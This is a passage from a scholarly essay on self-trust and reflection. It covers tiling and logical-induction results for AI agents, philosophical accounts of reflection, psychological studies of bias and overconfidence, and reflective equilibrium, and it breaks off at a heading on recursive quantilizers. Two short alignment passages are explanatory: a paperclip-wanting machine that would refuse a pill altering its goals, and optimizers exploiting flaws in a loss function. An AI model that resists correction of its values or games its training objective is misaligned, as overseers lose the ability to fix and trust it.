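The exact theorem replaces the sharp cutoff at p with a gradual one, so that a later credence barely above p gets almost no weight. With a sharp cutoff, the sentence "my credence in this on day m will be below 0.5" would be a counterexample, because the later credence settles very close to 0.5 and the sentence is false whenever that credence is slightly above 0.5. The gradual cutoff has the same purpose as the imperfect precision in Christiano and colleagues' result.

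### Why self-trust of this kind is possible

Löb's theorem applies to an agent that proves □P → P. A logical inductor doesn't need to prove this about its credences. It only expects its later credences to be good guides, with a margin of error, and we can't turn that expectation into the exact implication that step 6 of Löb's proof requires. Garrabrant and colleagues reason about the inductor from outside to prove that it will come to trust itself.

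The inductor also remains uncertain where Gödel's theorem rules out a proof. It becomes nearly certain that its axioms lead to no contradiction within a given number of steps, even if that number grows very fast from day to day. But the axioms of Peano arithmetic neither prove nor refute the claim that they will never lead to a contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the inductor's credence in any claim its axioms leave undecided settles strictly between 0 and 1. The inductor can therefore rely on its axioms without being certain that they are consistent.

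The guarantee concerns only what happens in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a logical inductor would still count as one if all its credences were set to 0 on the 23rd day. An agent therefore can't use the theorem to decide whether to trust what it will believe tomorrow. The known bounds on how quickly the credences improve are poor, and the algorithm uses its resources so inefficiently that its inventors call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm also doesn't make decisions, so an agent can't use it alone to decide which successor to accept.

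### Trusting a later decision

In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport study agents that choose whatever they expect to have the best results. By their definition, an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self, given the chance. The agent only has to expect that interfering wouldn't lead to better results, so it can trust its later self without proving that the later self reasons soundly.

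Their agents follow *updateless decision theory*, which means they take the action they would have wanted to commit to before knowing what situation they would be in. In one version, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. Such an agent has no reason to modify itself, as long as its rewards depend only on how it behaves and not on how it thinks. But this isn't a very interesting kind of trust, because the later self has nothing left to decide.

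In the other version, the agent makes each decision separately, and it may have good reason not to trust itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, and forgets the first choice before making the second. It gets \$10 if it presses green both times, \$5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is 80% confident that it will press red the other time, pressing red is worth 0.8 × \$5 = \$4 and pressing green only 0.2 × \$10 = \$2. It therefore presses red, although it would do better to force itself to press green both times.

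Demski and colleagues therefore assume that the agent's decisions are well coordinated, that each modification changes only one decision, and that forcing a decision is worth no more than making it freely. They can then prove that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, even if all it knows about its later decisions is that it will make them by the same rule.

The proof needs one more assumption, which they admit is rather strong. The agent must expect its later choice to be at least as good as the best option it can identify now. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. This assumption comes close to presupposing the trust that the theorem was meant to explain. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes it by allowing the agent to misjudge the value of its later choice. If this is the only source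 of error, the agent never expects to gain more from modifying itself than the amount of its misjudgment, and under certain learning conditions the average misjudgment shrinks to zero. This result is more realistic, but like the self-trust theorem, it gives the agent no assurance about any particular decision.

Demski has since weakened another assumption, that self-modification is a special kind of action that always works as intended. He describes the change in *Understanding Trust project update*. In the 2025 paper *Communication & Trust*, any action has some probability of disrupting the agent's reasoning, as when a pilot climbs to an altitude where she may think less clearly. This covers accidental changes as well as deliberate ones.

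Logical induction would be a natural source of credences for these agents, but Demski and colleagues explain that it doesn't yet work with updateless decision theory. That theory relies on the agent's earliest credences, and a logical inductor's earliest credences can be almost anything, because it has done little computation by then. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski mentions a limited tiling result for agents that use logical induction. He also thinks that researchers could solve the problem for such agents without learning much about when people should trust AI systems. According to *Abram Demski*, a page from the research training program MATS, his current project addresses that question more directly. It represents human scientific and philosophical progress with one logical inductor and AI progress with another, to study when one should trust the other.

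## Does reflection do the work that theories of agency give it?

People can't prove that their own reasoning is sound, but they can examine it, and many philosophers think this ability is important for more than catching mistakes. They hold that people have reasons, free will, responsibility or an especially good kind of knowledge because they can step back from a belief or desire and evaluate it. Hilary Kornblith argues in *On Reflection* (2012) that these theories greatly overestimate reflection. He uses *reflection* to mean thinking about one's own beliefs and desires, or about whether one's evidence supports a conclusion, with some norm in mind. The pilot reflects in this sense when she reads the altimeter and asks whether her fuel calculation was sound.

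### What reflection is supposed to provide

Christine Korsgaard thinks reflection is the source of reasons and obligations. Suppose Nora feels an urge to read her sister's diary. An animal would just act on its strongest urge, but Nora can ask whether hers is a good reason to act. For Korsgaard, Nora's scrutiny determines the answer rather than discovering it. If the urge withstands that scrutiny, she has a reason to act on it. If she rejects it because she couldn't act on it and still see herself as a loyal sister, she has an obligation not to. The cognitive scientist Nick Byrd notes that this appeal to identity doesn't suit every norm, since people don't have to identify as a certain kind of person to feel bound by a mathematical principle.

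Harry Frankfurt uses reflection to explain freedom. In his 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, he describes an addict who hates his addiction. The addict wants the drug, but he also wants his desire to stay clean to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt calls a want of this kind a *second-order volition*, and thinks the addict's will isn't free because he doesn't have the will he wants. Another addict has the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which one moves him. Frankfurt calls him a *wanton*, and thinks he isn't fully a person because he has no second-order volitions.

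Tyler Burge uses *critical reasoning* to mean evaluating one's own reasoning and correcting it in light of that evaluation. If the pilot concludes that a colleague's calculation is unreasonable, she may have a reason to tell him, but he is the one who has to change his mind. If she concludes this about her own calculation, she has a reason to change her mind straight away. Burge thinks a thinker can make this connection only if she has the concept "I". In *Reflection On*, Declan Smithies draws on Burge's further claim that a being without this concept wouldn't be fully responsible for what it believes.

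Reflection might also produce a higher grade of knowledge, as Sosa (2015) argues in *Knowledge, Reflection, and Action*. A person has *animal knowledge* when a reliable ability leads her to a true belief, even if she knows nothing about the ability. For *reflective knowledge*, she must also competently judge that her risk of error is low enough, by assessing her skill, the shape she is in, and her situation. The pilot may be good at arithmetic and have a clear view of her instruments, but the altimeter gives her a reason to doubt that she is in good shape.

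Sosa argues that people already make such assessments whenever they properly suspend judgment. If the pilot suspends judgment about whether she has enough fuel, she intends neither to affirm nor to deny that she does. Had the question never occurred to her, she would also lack an opinion, but without that intention. The intention makes sense only as a response to the risk of being wrong. Since affirming is the alternative to suspending, Sosa thinks that affirming something properly requires the same assessment. He allows that this assessment can be quick and even unconscious.

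While these accounts mostly concern a person examining her own mind, McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, starts with other people. Her model is learning chess, where a beginner comes to understand other players' moves by learning to shape her own by the rules. If her opponent moves a rook diagonally, she thinks that one of them has made a mistake, rather than that he is following unusual rules, and they settle between them who it was. McGeer thinks that people likewise learn to regulate their minds by shared norms, such as norms about what to believe on given evidence, and that they go on relying on one another for correction. In *The self regulating mind* (2002), she and Pettit argue that human beings satisfy such constraints by design, as Pettit's robot does, but can also represent them as constraints and adjust themselves to satisfy them more often.

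### Does reflection need further reflection?

Kornblith's first objection is that requiring reflection leads to a regress. The philosopher Laurence BonJour describes Norman, who is reliably clairvoyant but has no evidence that he or anyone else is. Through clairvoyance, Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks this belief is unjustified because Norman had a duty to reflect on it and didn't. Suppose Norman does reflect and concludes that the belief is well founded. His conclusion is also a belief, so he must reflect on it before it can justify anything, and then on whatever he concludes from that. Whenever he stops, he relies on something he hasn't examined. BonJour's requirement also implies that most people have very few justified beliefs, because they form most of their beliefs without reflecting.

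Frankfurt's account has the same problem. The unwilling addict's wish to be moved by his desire to stay clean is also a desire. If a desire counts as his own only once he has endorsed it, he must endorse this wish too, and so on. Frankfurt replied that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with one of his desires. But he then must explain why a decisive second-order desire should have more authority than a decisive desire for the drug.

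The regress begins only if people must actually reflect. Chudnoff (2015), in *On Reflection, by Hilary Kornblith*, points out that a weaker requirement avoids it. Perhaps, for her belief to be justified, a person needs only a good reason to think it is well supported, whether or not she has thought about it. For example, someone who believes there is a hand in front of her because she sees it has a good reason for her belief. The fact that she believes it because she sees it is also a good reason to think her belief is well supported. She doesn't need to form the belief that it is well supported, so she doesn't need to justify that belief either.

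Smithies develops a similar idea in more detail. On his view, a justified belief is one that would survive *ideal* critical reflection on the person's actual basis for it. The person doesn't have to reflect, or even be able to. A toddler who sees a cat can have a justified belief that there is a cat, because an idealized version of the toddler with the same evidence would keep it. An idealized Norman would notice that he had no reason to trust his hunch, and would drop it. A belief could survive any amount of reflection, even though people can only reflect for so long.

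Smithies appeals to ideal reflection because people who reflect badly may abandon justified beliefs and keep unjustified ones. He defines ideal reflection as reflection that is itself fully justified, which makes his account circular. In *Why Justification Matters*, he argues that the account is still informative because it links what a person is justified in believing with what she is justified in believing *about* her justification. The claim that the two are linked is substantive, and philosophers who defend level-splitting deny it.

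The account also has odd consequences. Someone who hasn't reflected is justified in believing that she hasn't, but this belief wouldn't survive reflection. Smithies responds that we should ignore such side effects of reflecting. The case of the logician Gottlob Frege is more serious. He accepted an axiom about sets from which Bertrand Russell later derived a contradiction. By ordinary standards Frege's belief was justified, but it wouldn't have survived ideal reflection. Smithies holds that ordinary standards approximate the ideal while making allowances for human limits.

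This answers the regress, but it creates a problem for theories of agency. If a belief is justified because ideal reflection would preserve it, actual reflection isn't what makes it justified. Smithies points out that Korsgaard can't use his idealization, because she wants to explain where norms come from and the idea of fully justified reflection already presupposes them. She appeals instead to a person who keeps asking for reasons until reaching an answer that nobody could deny, but someone can reflect for a very long time and still do it badly.

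### Do people know their own reasons?

Kornblith also argues that reflection is often unreliable. Ambardekar (2024), in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, separates two claims in this argument, that people are bad at identifying why they believe what they do and that reflecting rarely improves their beliefs.

In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose the best of several identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. People chose the pair on the far right about four times as often as the pair on the far left. They explained their choices by features such as the knit or the workmanship, not by position.

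In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch immediately in only about 13% of these trials. In the rest, they usually explained the choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Johansson and Hall call this *choice blindness*.

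Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg found something similar in 2012 with moral opinions, which helps answer the objection that nothing depended on these choices and that people may have had only a slight preference. They secretly reversed two of each person's survey answers. Of the participants, 69% missed at least one reversal, and many went on to argue for the opposite of what they had just said.

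A person can sincerely explain a choice by giving reasons that had nothing to do with why she made it. Ambardekar accepts this, but denies that people need to know why they hold a belief in order to correct it. He imagines two detectives who believe that a butler committed a murder. One asks himself what his reasons are and finds some that satisfy him, without realizing that he believes it because he hates people of the butler's race. The other ignores how he formed the belief and goes through the evidence again. He discovers that the butler's employer planted some of it, and he changes his mind. Smithies makes a similar point about a shopper choosing between pairs of stockings. She may be unable to discover that their position influenced her, but she can look again and see that she has no reason to think one pair better than another.

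This is a good reply to the claim that reflection requires knowing one's own reasons. But it doesn't show how often a second look succeeds, because the prejudice that produced a belief can also affect how a person reads the evidence the second time.

### Do people notice their own biases?

In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross asked people in three surveys how susceptible they were to various biases. People rated themselves as less susceptible than the average American, their classmates in a seminar, and other travelers at an airport. In a follow-up study, participants who had rated themselves as better than average read a description of how this tendency could have affected their ratings. Only 24% accepted that it had, and most insisted that their ratings were accurate.

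Some of these people may have been less biased than average, but they can't all have been. Pronin (2007) traces the blind spot partly to how people assess themselves. They look for bias among their conscious thoughts, don't find any, and conclude that they are unbiased. But bias tends to operate unconsciously, so this reflection can help produce the wrong verdict. People are also convinced that they see things as they are, so they think that anyone who disagrees must be biased.

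Research experience doesn't seem to make people better at judging their own bias. According to *Biases in ecological research*, scientists thought bias was a much smaller risk in their own studies than in others' studies in the same field. The gap was twice as large among senior scientists as among early-career scientists. The survey only measured opinions, so senior scientists may really be more careful.

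Later work suggests that the blind spot depends on how researchers ask the question. In *Bias in bias recognition*, Wang and Jeon (2020) also found that people attributed more bias to others than to themselves, but the difference faded when participants made predictions about themselves and others at the same time. *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?* repeated a related experiment, which had found that people think their own decisions are less predictable than other people's. The three replications found considerably smaller effects, and little or no effect when the same participants rated both themselves and others. Comparing themselves with others apparently helps people correct some of the bias they would miss when considering only themselves.

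### Does confidence track accuracy?

Studies of people's calibration have often found overconfidence. In a 1991 experiment by Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting, people answered typical general-knowledge questions with an average confidence of 67%, but only 53% of their answers were right. The researchers suspected that people who write such questions tend to pick tricky ones. So they also asked which of two German cities was larger, and chose the cities at random. On these questions, the average confidence was 71%, and 72% of the answers were right.

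The choice of questions can't explain all overconfidence. In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman asked people to answer questions with a range, such as a span of years for the first manned hot-air balloon flight. The ranges were systematically too narrow given how accurate people's information was, and sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been.

Another dispute concerns people who are bad at a task. Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported in 1999 that students who scored in the bottom quarter on tests of humor, grammar and logic were on average at the 12th percentile, but put themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning proposed that people who lack a skill also lack what they would need to notice that they lack it, an idea now known as the *Dunning–Kruger effect*.

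Critics reply that much of this pattern could be a statistical artifact. Suppose everyone guessed that they were at the 62nd percentile. The bottom quarter, who average about the 12th percentile, would overestimate themselves by 50 points, and the top quarter, who average about the 88th, would underestimate themselves by 26. But the weakest students would have no less insight than the strongest, because nobody's guess would reflect their score. In 2020, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski compared 929 people's intelligence test results with their self-ratings, using methods that avoid this problem, and found little sign of the effect.

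But the artifact may not explain the whole pattern. Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths gave thousands of people tests of grammar and logic for a 2021 paper. Their results best fit a model in which weaker performers are worse at telling whether each of their answers is right. Like Will, who was worse than Vera at reading X-rays, these performers may still be making full use of the little information they have.

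Feedback doesn't always correct overconfidence. Patrick Heck, Daniel Benjamin and colleagues surveyed 3,388 tournament chess players, who had played for almost 19 years on average and had public ratings based on their results. On average, they thought they were 89 points better than their ratings indicated. By the usual formula, a player that much stronger than her opponent would be expected to score about 63%, counting a draw as half a win. A year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they thought they deserved. The weakest players overestimated themselves most, while the best were well calibrated.

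Eyewitnesses can judge their own accuracy much better. In a 2017 review, John Wixted and Gary Wells concluded that a witness's confidence is a good guide to accuracy if the police conduct a fair lineup and immediately record how confident the witness is. Under those conditions, the accuracy of highly confident identifications was usually well over 90%. Witnesses' confidence later in court is a much worse guide, because other people's comments may have raised it by then.

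People's confidence in a particular answer can therefore be informative, even if it is often too high. Their opinions about how skilled or unbiased they are, and about why they made a choice, seem less trustworthy. This matters for Sosa, who wants people to consider both their risk of error on a question and their skill in answering questions of that kind. The pilot would do better to estimate her skill from a record of past calculations than from her general impression of herself.

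### Reflecting with other people

Someone who examines a belief may end up only defending it. Ambardekar reviews evidence that people remember facts better and accept evidence more easily when these support their beliefs. Kornblith concludes that reflection is often little more than self-congratulation.

Smithies replies that some of the evidence is positive. In one experiment, people did better at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, when they had to give a reason for each move. In another, deliberation counteracted people's tendency to give more money to one identified victim than to a large number of anonymous ones. The second result is less clearly an improvement, because participants became less generous to the identified victim but no more generous to the others.

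Ambardekar's main reply is that Kornblith considers only people who reflect alone. He describes a 2016 experiment in which Emmanuel Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Hugo Mercier used a trick similar to the one with the photographs. They asked people to give arguments for their answers, and later tried to pass off a person's own argument as someone else's. More than half of those who fell for it rejected the argument, and they were more likely to reject it if it was invalid. So they could recognize a bad argument, but hadn't done so when they gave it themselves.

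This would explain why people often reason better in groups. Suppose five machines take five minutes to make five widgets. How long would 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? Most people answer 100 minutes, but the right answer is five. Ambardekar cites a report that when people work alone on a test of three such questions, 83% get at least one wrong and about a third get all three wrong. In groups of three or more, according to the same report, nobody gets any wrong. Such a perfect record probably wouldn't hold everywhere, but groups have an advantage because only one member has to see the answer, and she can then show the others why it is right. Groups don't always depend on their best member, since they have done better than the best individuals in experiments with puzzles about which letters stand for which numbers.

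Moral and political questions are harder because nobody can demonstrate the answer in this way. Ambardekar points out that public debate helped to turn the British Parliament against slavery, but that the debates in the United States ended in civil war. People who already agree can become more extreme when they discuss an issue, and people who disagree deeply can become more stubborn. He thinks that groups do best with a moderate range of opinions. Ambardekar argues that the evidence against solitary reflection doesn't show social reflection to be unreliable, but he doesn't claim that social reflection is reliable overall. Even this modest conclusion implies that a person who wants to correct her beliefs should usually look for a critic rather than just think harder.

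### Acting against one's best judgment

Korsgaard and Frankfurt both assume that a person's reflective judgment has a special authority over her impulses. In *Moral Worth*, Nomy Arpaly challenges this with an example from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a white boy, is traveling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, can't find one, and sets off to report him. But when two slave hunters ask him whether the man on the raft is black or white, he can't bring himself to tell the truth. He lies to protect Jim, and thinks that he has been weak and done wrong.

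Arpaly calls this *inverse akrasia*, which means doing the right thing against one's best judgment. She doesn't think it always deserves praise. If Huck had protected Jim on reflex, he would have done the right thing only by accident. But on her reading, Huck has talked and lived with Jim long enough to perceive him as a person like himself, without ever consciously concluding that he is one. He protects Jim because Jim is a person, which is the reason that makes it right, though Huck doesn't know that it is a good reason.

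She contrasts Huck with Ron, an extremist who thinks killing people is generally not wrong but killing a fellow Jew is. He would like to kill Tamara, but holds back because she is Jewish and he wants to do what is right. Ron follows his moral judgment and does the right thing, yet he deserves no praise, because Tamara's ethnicity isn't what makes it wrong to kill her. Following one's best judgment is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for acting on good reasons.

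These cases are about praise, but Arpaly made a similar argument about rationality in 2000. In her example, Emily has always judged that she should do a doctorate in chemistry. During the program she grows restless and unhappy, in response to facts that are good reasons for her to leave. She quits without deciding that she ought to, and may think that she is being irrational. *Acting rationally* (2019), a summary of Arpaly's argument, concludes that she quits rationally. Her feelings responded to reasons that her considered judgment left out. Emily resembles the agent in Agolli's example, which had a reliable signal that its self-assessment couldn't use.

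Twain's novel may not support Arpaly as well as it seems to. In the final chapters, which Clarke (2020) discusses in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, a family has imprisoned Jim in a cabin. Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer could free him easily, but Tom prefers to stage an elaborate escape like those in adventure stories. For three weeks they fill the cabin with rats, snakes and spiders. They hide a piece of a candlestick in Jim's food, which badly damages his teeth. Huck goes along with this and shows no concern for Jim. Clarke doubts that Huck could behave this way if he had really come to see Jim as a person.

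Clarke also points out that after lying to the slave hunters, Huck decides to stop worrying about right and wrong and do whatever is easiest. He thinks the novel shows how much people need conscious deliberation to overcome bad moral assumptions. Huck never works out what is wrong with slavery, so he protects Jim on one occasion and helps torment him on another. Even before he meets the slave hunters, Huck disapproves of Jim's plan to free his children.

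Arpaly can reply that she needs only a possible person like the Huck she describes, and she herself says that his motives are open to interpretation. In that form, her argument holds even if Clarke's reading of Huck is right. But Clarke's criticism does show that without reflection, Huck can't turn what he noticed about Jim into a general view and apply it in a new situation.

Arpaly's argument is also hard to turn into advice. Emily's restlessness might have been a response to good reasons, but it could just as easily have been boredom that would have passed in a week. She may not be able to tell which until later. At most, she can treat the feeling as evidence and ask whether she has overlooked something. Asking this is another act of reflection, though it begins with a feeling that her earlier reflection failed to explain.

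### What can the accounts keep?

Huck's case is especially awkward for Korsgaard. When he reflects, he rejects his urge to protect Jim and endorses the thought that he should return Miss Watson's property, so on a simple version of her theory he is obligated to turn Jim in. She can answer that Huck stopped too soon, and that a person who reflected all the way would reject slavery. But to guarantee this, she would have to assume that he reflects well, not just at length. Frankfurt's theory has a related problem. Huck wants his conscience to move him and it doesn't, so he is in the same position as the unwilling addict. If Arpaly is right about his motives, the impulse that defeats his conscience belongs to him at least as much as his conscience does.

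Sosa's account is less vulnerable, because he already allows for good unreflective knowledge. He describes someone who remembers being mistreated at noon on a certain day in childhood. Later she learns that people's memories of such events are much less reliable than common sense suggests. Her own memory of it is excellent, but she has no way to show this. Sosa thinks that once the question is under scrutiny, she should go by the reasons she has now. She may then lose a true belief that she would have kept if she hadn't reflected, but she can defend her answers to other people, which matters in places like a court or a laboratory.

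It isn't clear that reflection is enough even for this. In *Agent-Awareness in Reflective Knowledge*, Mason imagines a study participant who sees a researcher's notes in a coffee shop and reads that the researchers manipulated the beliefs of participants A to F but not those of G to L. She is participant L but doesn't know it, so she learns that L's beliefs are in good order without learning that hers are. Even if she found out that she was L, she could treat the good order of her beliefs as just another fact about herself, like her height. Mason argues that the more ambitious benefits Sosa claims for reflective knowledge require a person to treat her beliefs as hers to decide on and defend. Burge's account depends on this too, since a verdict on her own reasoning gives her an immediate reason to change her mind.

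Smithies thinks that reflection is valuable mainly because it makes people responsible, rather than reliable. If a neighbor's dog destroys someone's flowers, we blame the neighbor, not the dog. Blaming someone means demanding that they comply with a norm, which is pointless if they can't understand the norm or use it to regulate their behavior. Smithies concludes that only creatures with the capacity to reflect can be responsible. This argument avoids the regress because responsibility requires only the capacity to reflect. It is also compatible with Arpaly's view of Huck, who has that capacity even though his best action went against his judgment.

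However, the argument does depend on understanding a norm sometimes changing what people believe or do. If it never did, blaming people would be as pointless as blaming the dog. The experiments don't show that it never does. They also suggest that people are more likely to change their minds when someone else challenges them, and blaming a person is a way of challenging them.

McGeer's account fits this evidence best, because she doesn't expect people to keep their minds in order alone. A chess player who overlooks many of her mistakes and overrates herself by 89 points can still improve, as long as her opponents point out those mistakes and she is willing to learn from them. But this only helps if the people around her have norms worth sharing, and most of Huck's neighbors would have told him to turn Jim in.

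## What if the norm the agent judges by is itself mistaken?

Huck's neighbors would have condemned him by a norm they held sincerely and applied correctly. Self-assessment can't expose the mistake in such a norm, because the agent checks only whether its judgment meets the norm.

Suppose Hugo follows the rule that the more times something has happened in a row, the less likely it is to happen next time. His bus has been late on each of the last 20 workdays, so he is 90% confident that it will be on time tomorrow. He then checks his reasoning. He has remembered and counted the days correctly, and he has understood and applied his rule correctly. His verdict that he has met his norm is therefore right, but the bus will probably be late again, since it has been late for 20 workdays in a row.

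Hugo could look at his record instead. In the past two weeks he has predicted ten times that the bus would be on time, and he was wrong every time. Most people would count this against the rule. But Hugo applies the rule to its own record, sees ten failures in a row, and concludes that the rule is due to succeed.

Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove about its own soundness, but Hugo isn't trying to prove anything. Even with a perfect memory and unlimited time to think, he would have the same problem.

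### Settings that survive reflection

*Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, defines its title term as a feature of an agent that has several possible settings and that reflection leaves unchanged. An agent with any one of those settings would, other things being equal, choose to keep it.

The standard example is about what an agent wants. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he foresees that he would then kill people, and he doesn't want that now. A machine that wants only paperclips would refuse a pill that made it care about human welfare, because it would then make fewer paperclips. Both reason correctly from what they want, but they still end up wanting opposite things.

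Rules for forming credences can work in the same way. Suppose Hugo's friend Petra expects runs to continue, so her credence that the bus will be late tomorrow is 0.9, while his is 0.1. If Hugo scores this one credence by the Brier score, he expects an inaccuracy of

0.1 × (1 − 0.1)² + 0.9 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.09.

If he adopted Petra's credence, he would expect

0.1 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.9 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.73.

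So he would refuse a pill that made him think like Petra, and she would refuse one that made her think like him, for the same reason and with the same numbers. Any strictly proper score has this effect. Arbital makes the general point about priors, the credences an agent has before it gets any evidence. An agent will want its copies to share its prior, or to have a version of it updated on evidence.

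More intelligence doesn't help either. If an AI system couldn't understand general relativity or kept losing at poker, we could expect it to overcome these failings as it understood the world better. But wanting paperclips doesn't stop a machine from getting what it wants, so a more intelligent machine would just make them more efficiently. Whether its goal is a mistake depends on whose standards we use, and Arbital calls such settings bad from a human point of view. Hugo's rule, however, gets the bus wrong by anyone's standards.

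Not every bad norm is stable in this way. In a footnote to *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, Millgram (2014) recalls Nietzsche's idea that values end up overcoming themselves. Someone thoroughly trained in intellectual honesty, for example, will eventually ask honestly whether honesty is worth so much. Millgram thinks Nietzsche exaggerated, but adds that most people's views, including his own, don't hold up under questioning. People usually hold many norms that don't quite fit together, and the conflicts give them a reason to reconsider some of them.

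### Adjusting norms and judgments to each other

The obvious way to defend a norm is to derive it from a more general one, but sooner or later the more general norms run out. Hahn (2016), in *From Worked-out Practice to Justified Norms by Producing a Reflective Equilibrium*, gives the example of Rudy, who comes back into a friend's living room, finds Harry smoking, and asks him to stop. Harry asks why. Rudy answers that people should stop smoking when someone in the same room asks them to, and Harry asks why he should accept that. Rudy could derive this norm from the more general one that people should stop harming others when asked, since smoke is harmful, but Harry can question that norm too.

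In 1955 Nelson Goodman suggested a different procedure for rules of inference. We change a rule if it leads to an inference we can't accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. Rules and inferences therefore justify each other, which Goodman admitted "looks flagrantly circular" (Encyclopedia.com, *Reflective Equilibrium*). John Rawls applied the idea to justice in 1971 and gave the name *reflective equilibrium* to the state in which principles and judgments agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the procedure is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

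Rawls starts with *considered judgments*, which people make when they are well informed, calm, and have nothing to gain from the answer. In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, a person looks for principles that match these judgments and makes only minor corrections. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics. She may then change any of her judgments, including the ones she started with.

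Suppose Harry and Rudy go on to agree that people should stop harming someone when that person asks. Then Rudy thinks of a baker who asks a rival to stop selling cheaper bread because it is ruining him. Neither of them thinks the rival has to stop, so they change the principle to fit that judgment by restricting it to bodily harm. Next, Harry remembers smoking beside a friend's baby, which had seemed fine because nobody objected. But the baby was breathing the smoke and had no way to object. Harry gives up his judgment that smoking there was fine, and they reword the principle to cover people who can't ask.

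The method can also help Hugo, up to a point. By his rule, the sun is very unlikely to rise tomorrow, since it has risen every day so far. He can't accept this, and his confidence in the sunrise didn't come from the rule, so he finally has a judgment that counts against it. But Goodman's procedure only requires him to change the rule somehow. He could restrict it to buses, coins and dice, and then his judgments and his rule would agree even though he would still be wrong about the bus.

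The main objection to reflective equilibrium is that a person can reach it by making her errors consistent with one another. Millgram cites Stephen Stich, who called the method "cultural chauvinism" when philosophers use it to choose rules of reasoning, because it preserves so much of what they already think.

Millgram thinks that whether the method works depends on what the norms are for. It works well for grammar, because a language is a tool for communicating and its users have to know how to use it. The real rules of English couldn't be the ones in a German grammar book without anyone knowing it. But if we reason in order to be right about facts that we don't control, our rules of inference could be in perfect equilibrium and still lead to conclusions that don't match the facts. The physicists who developed quantum electrodynamics didn't try to fit anyone's intuitions. On this view, the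 method suits Harry and Rudy, since people have to be able to live by a norm about smoking, but Hugo needs something more.

Defenders of the wide version can reply that it also lets Hugo study probability and learn why a fair coin that has just landed heads five times is no more likely than before to land tails. The philosopher Norman Daniels adds the condition that a background theory should rest on different judgments from the ones that support the principle, because otherwise it only repeats them. Such a theory would be a real check on Hugo's rule, but only if he finds it convincing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that principles and theories affect the equilibrium only by convincing the person who is deliberating.

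Rawls also allows people to discard judgments in which they have little confidence, which can remove ones they need. The encyclopedia describes someone with far-right commitments who is faintly drawn to equality and liberty. If he has to leave out these hesitant judgments at the start, he may never find the principles that would have supported them.

Millgram suggests that when a person's views have settled into equilibrium, she should take it as a sign to try out a critic's views as her own. He builds on Menachem Fisch and Yitzhak Benbaji's argument that a trusted critic can unsettle a position that nobody could refute from the inside. But he worries that in their version, a person can be unsettled without having a reason to change her views. Couples often absorb each other's opinions and tastes, then go back to their old ones after a breakup. If Hugo adopts Petra's rule only because he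 likes her, it may not outlast the friendship.

### Learning norms without a final authority

Beisbart, Betz and Brun found almost no earlier attempts to state this method exactly, and offered their own formal model in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021). In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Abram Demski takes up a similar problem in machine learning, asking how a system could learn what correct behavior is when nobody can define it and every source of information about it is sometimes wrong.

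His main example is learning a language. A child hears sentences with mistakes, adults who correct her are sometimes wrong, and the rules in grammar books have exceptions. What people say, approve of, or write down as a rule is good evidence of correct English but doesn't define it. Yet nearly every child learns correct English, and some come to write better than their teachers.

Designers usually train a system with a *loss function*, a formula that scores its outputs. If the formula is slightly wrong, a system that optimizes well will exploit the error. The designers could have the system learn from people's feedback what they value, but then they need a rule for interpreting the feedback, and this rule may be wrong too. The system could also learn that rule, but this requires a further rule. Demski doesn't think anyone will find a perfect rule at any of these levels, so he wants a system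 that people can correct at every level.

| Requirement | Problem it answers |
|---|---|
| Uncertain feedback | Teachers are sometimes unsure or wrong, so the system shouldn't treat what they say as certain. |
| Reinterpretable feedback | People don't always say what they mean. "Weird" can mean "unusual" or "bad". |
| No perfect loss function | Any fixed formula has errors that a strong optimizer can exploit. |
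| Learning at all levels | A fixed rule for learning values can be as faulty as a fixed set of values. |
| Sharing between levels | The levels never end, but people can give only so much feedback. |
| Process-level feedback | Bad reasoning can produce an answer that looks fine. |
| Whole-process feedback | If one part supervises the rest and nobody can correct it, its faults will remain. |
| Generalizing from process-level feedback | People can't inspect every line of reasoning. |

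The last requirement is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose a system gives four hypotheses a probability of 0.25 each, and two of them share a flawed step. A trainer notices the flaw in one of the two and rules out that hypothesis. Ordinary Bayesian updating then raises each of the other three to about 0.33, including the second flawed one, although the trainer has just found a reason to distrust it.

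### Recursive quantilizers

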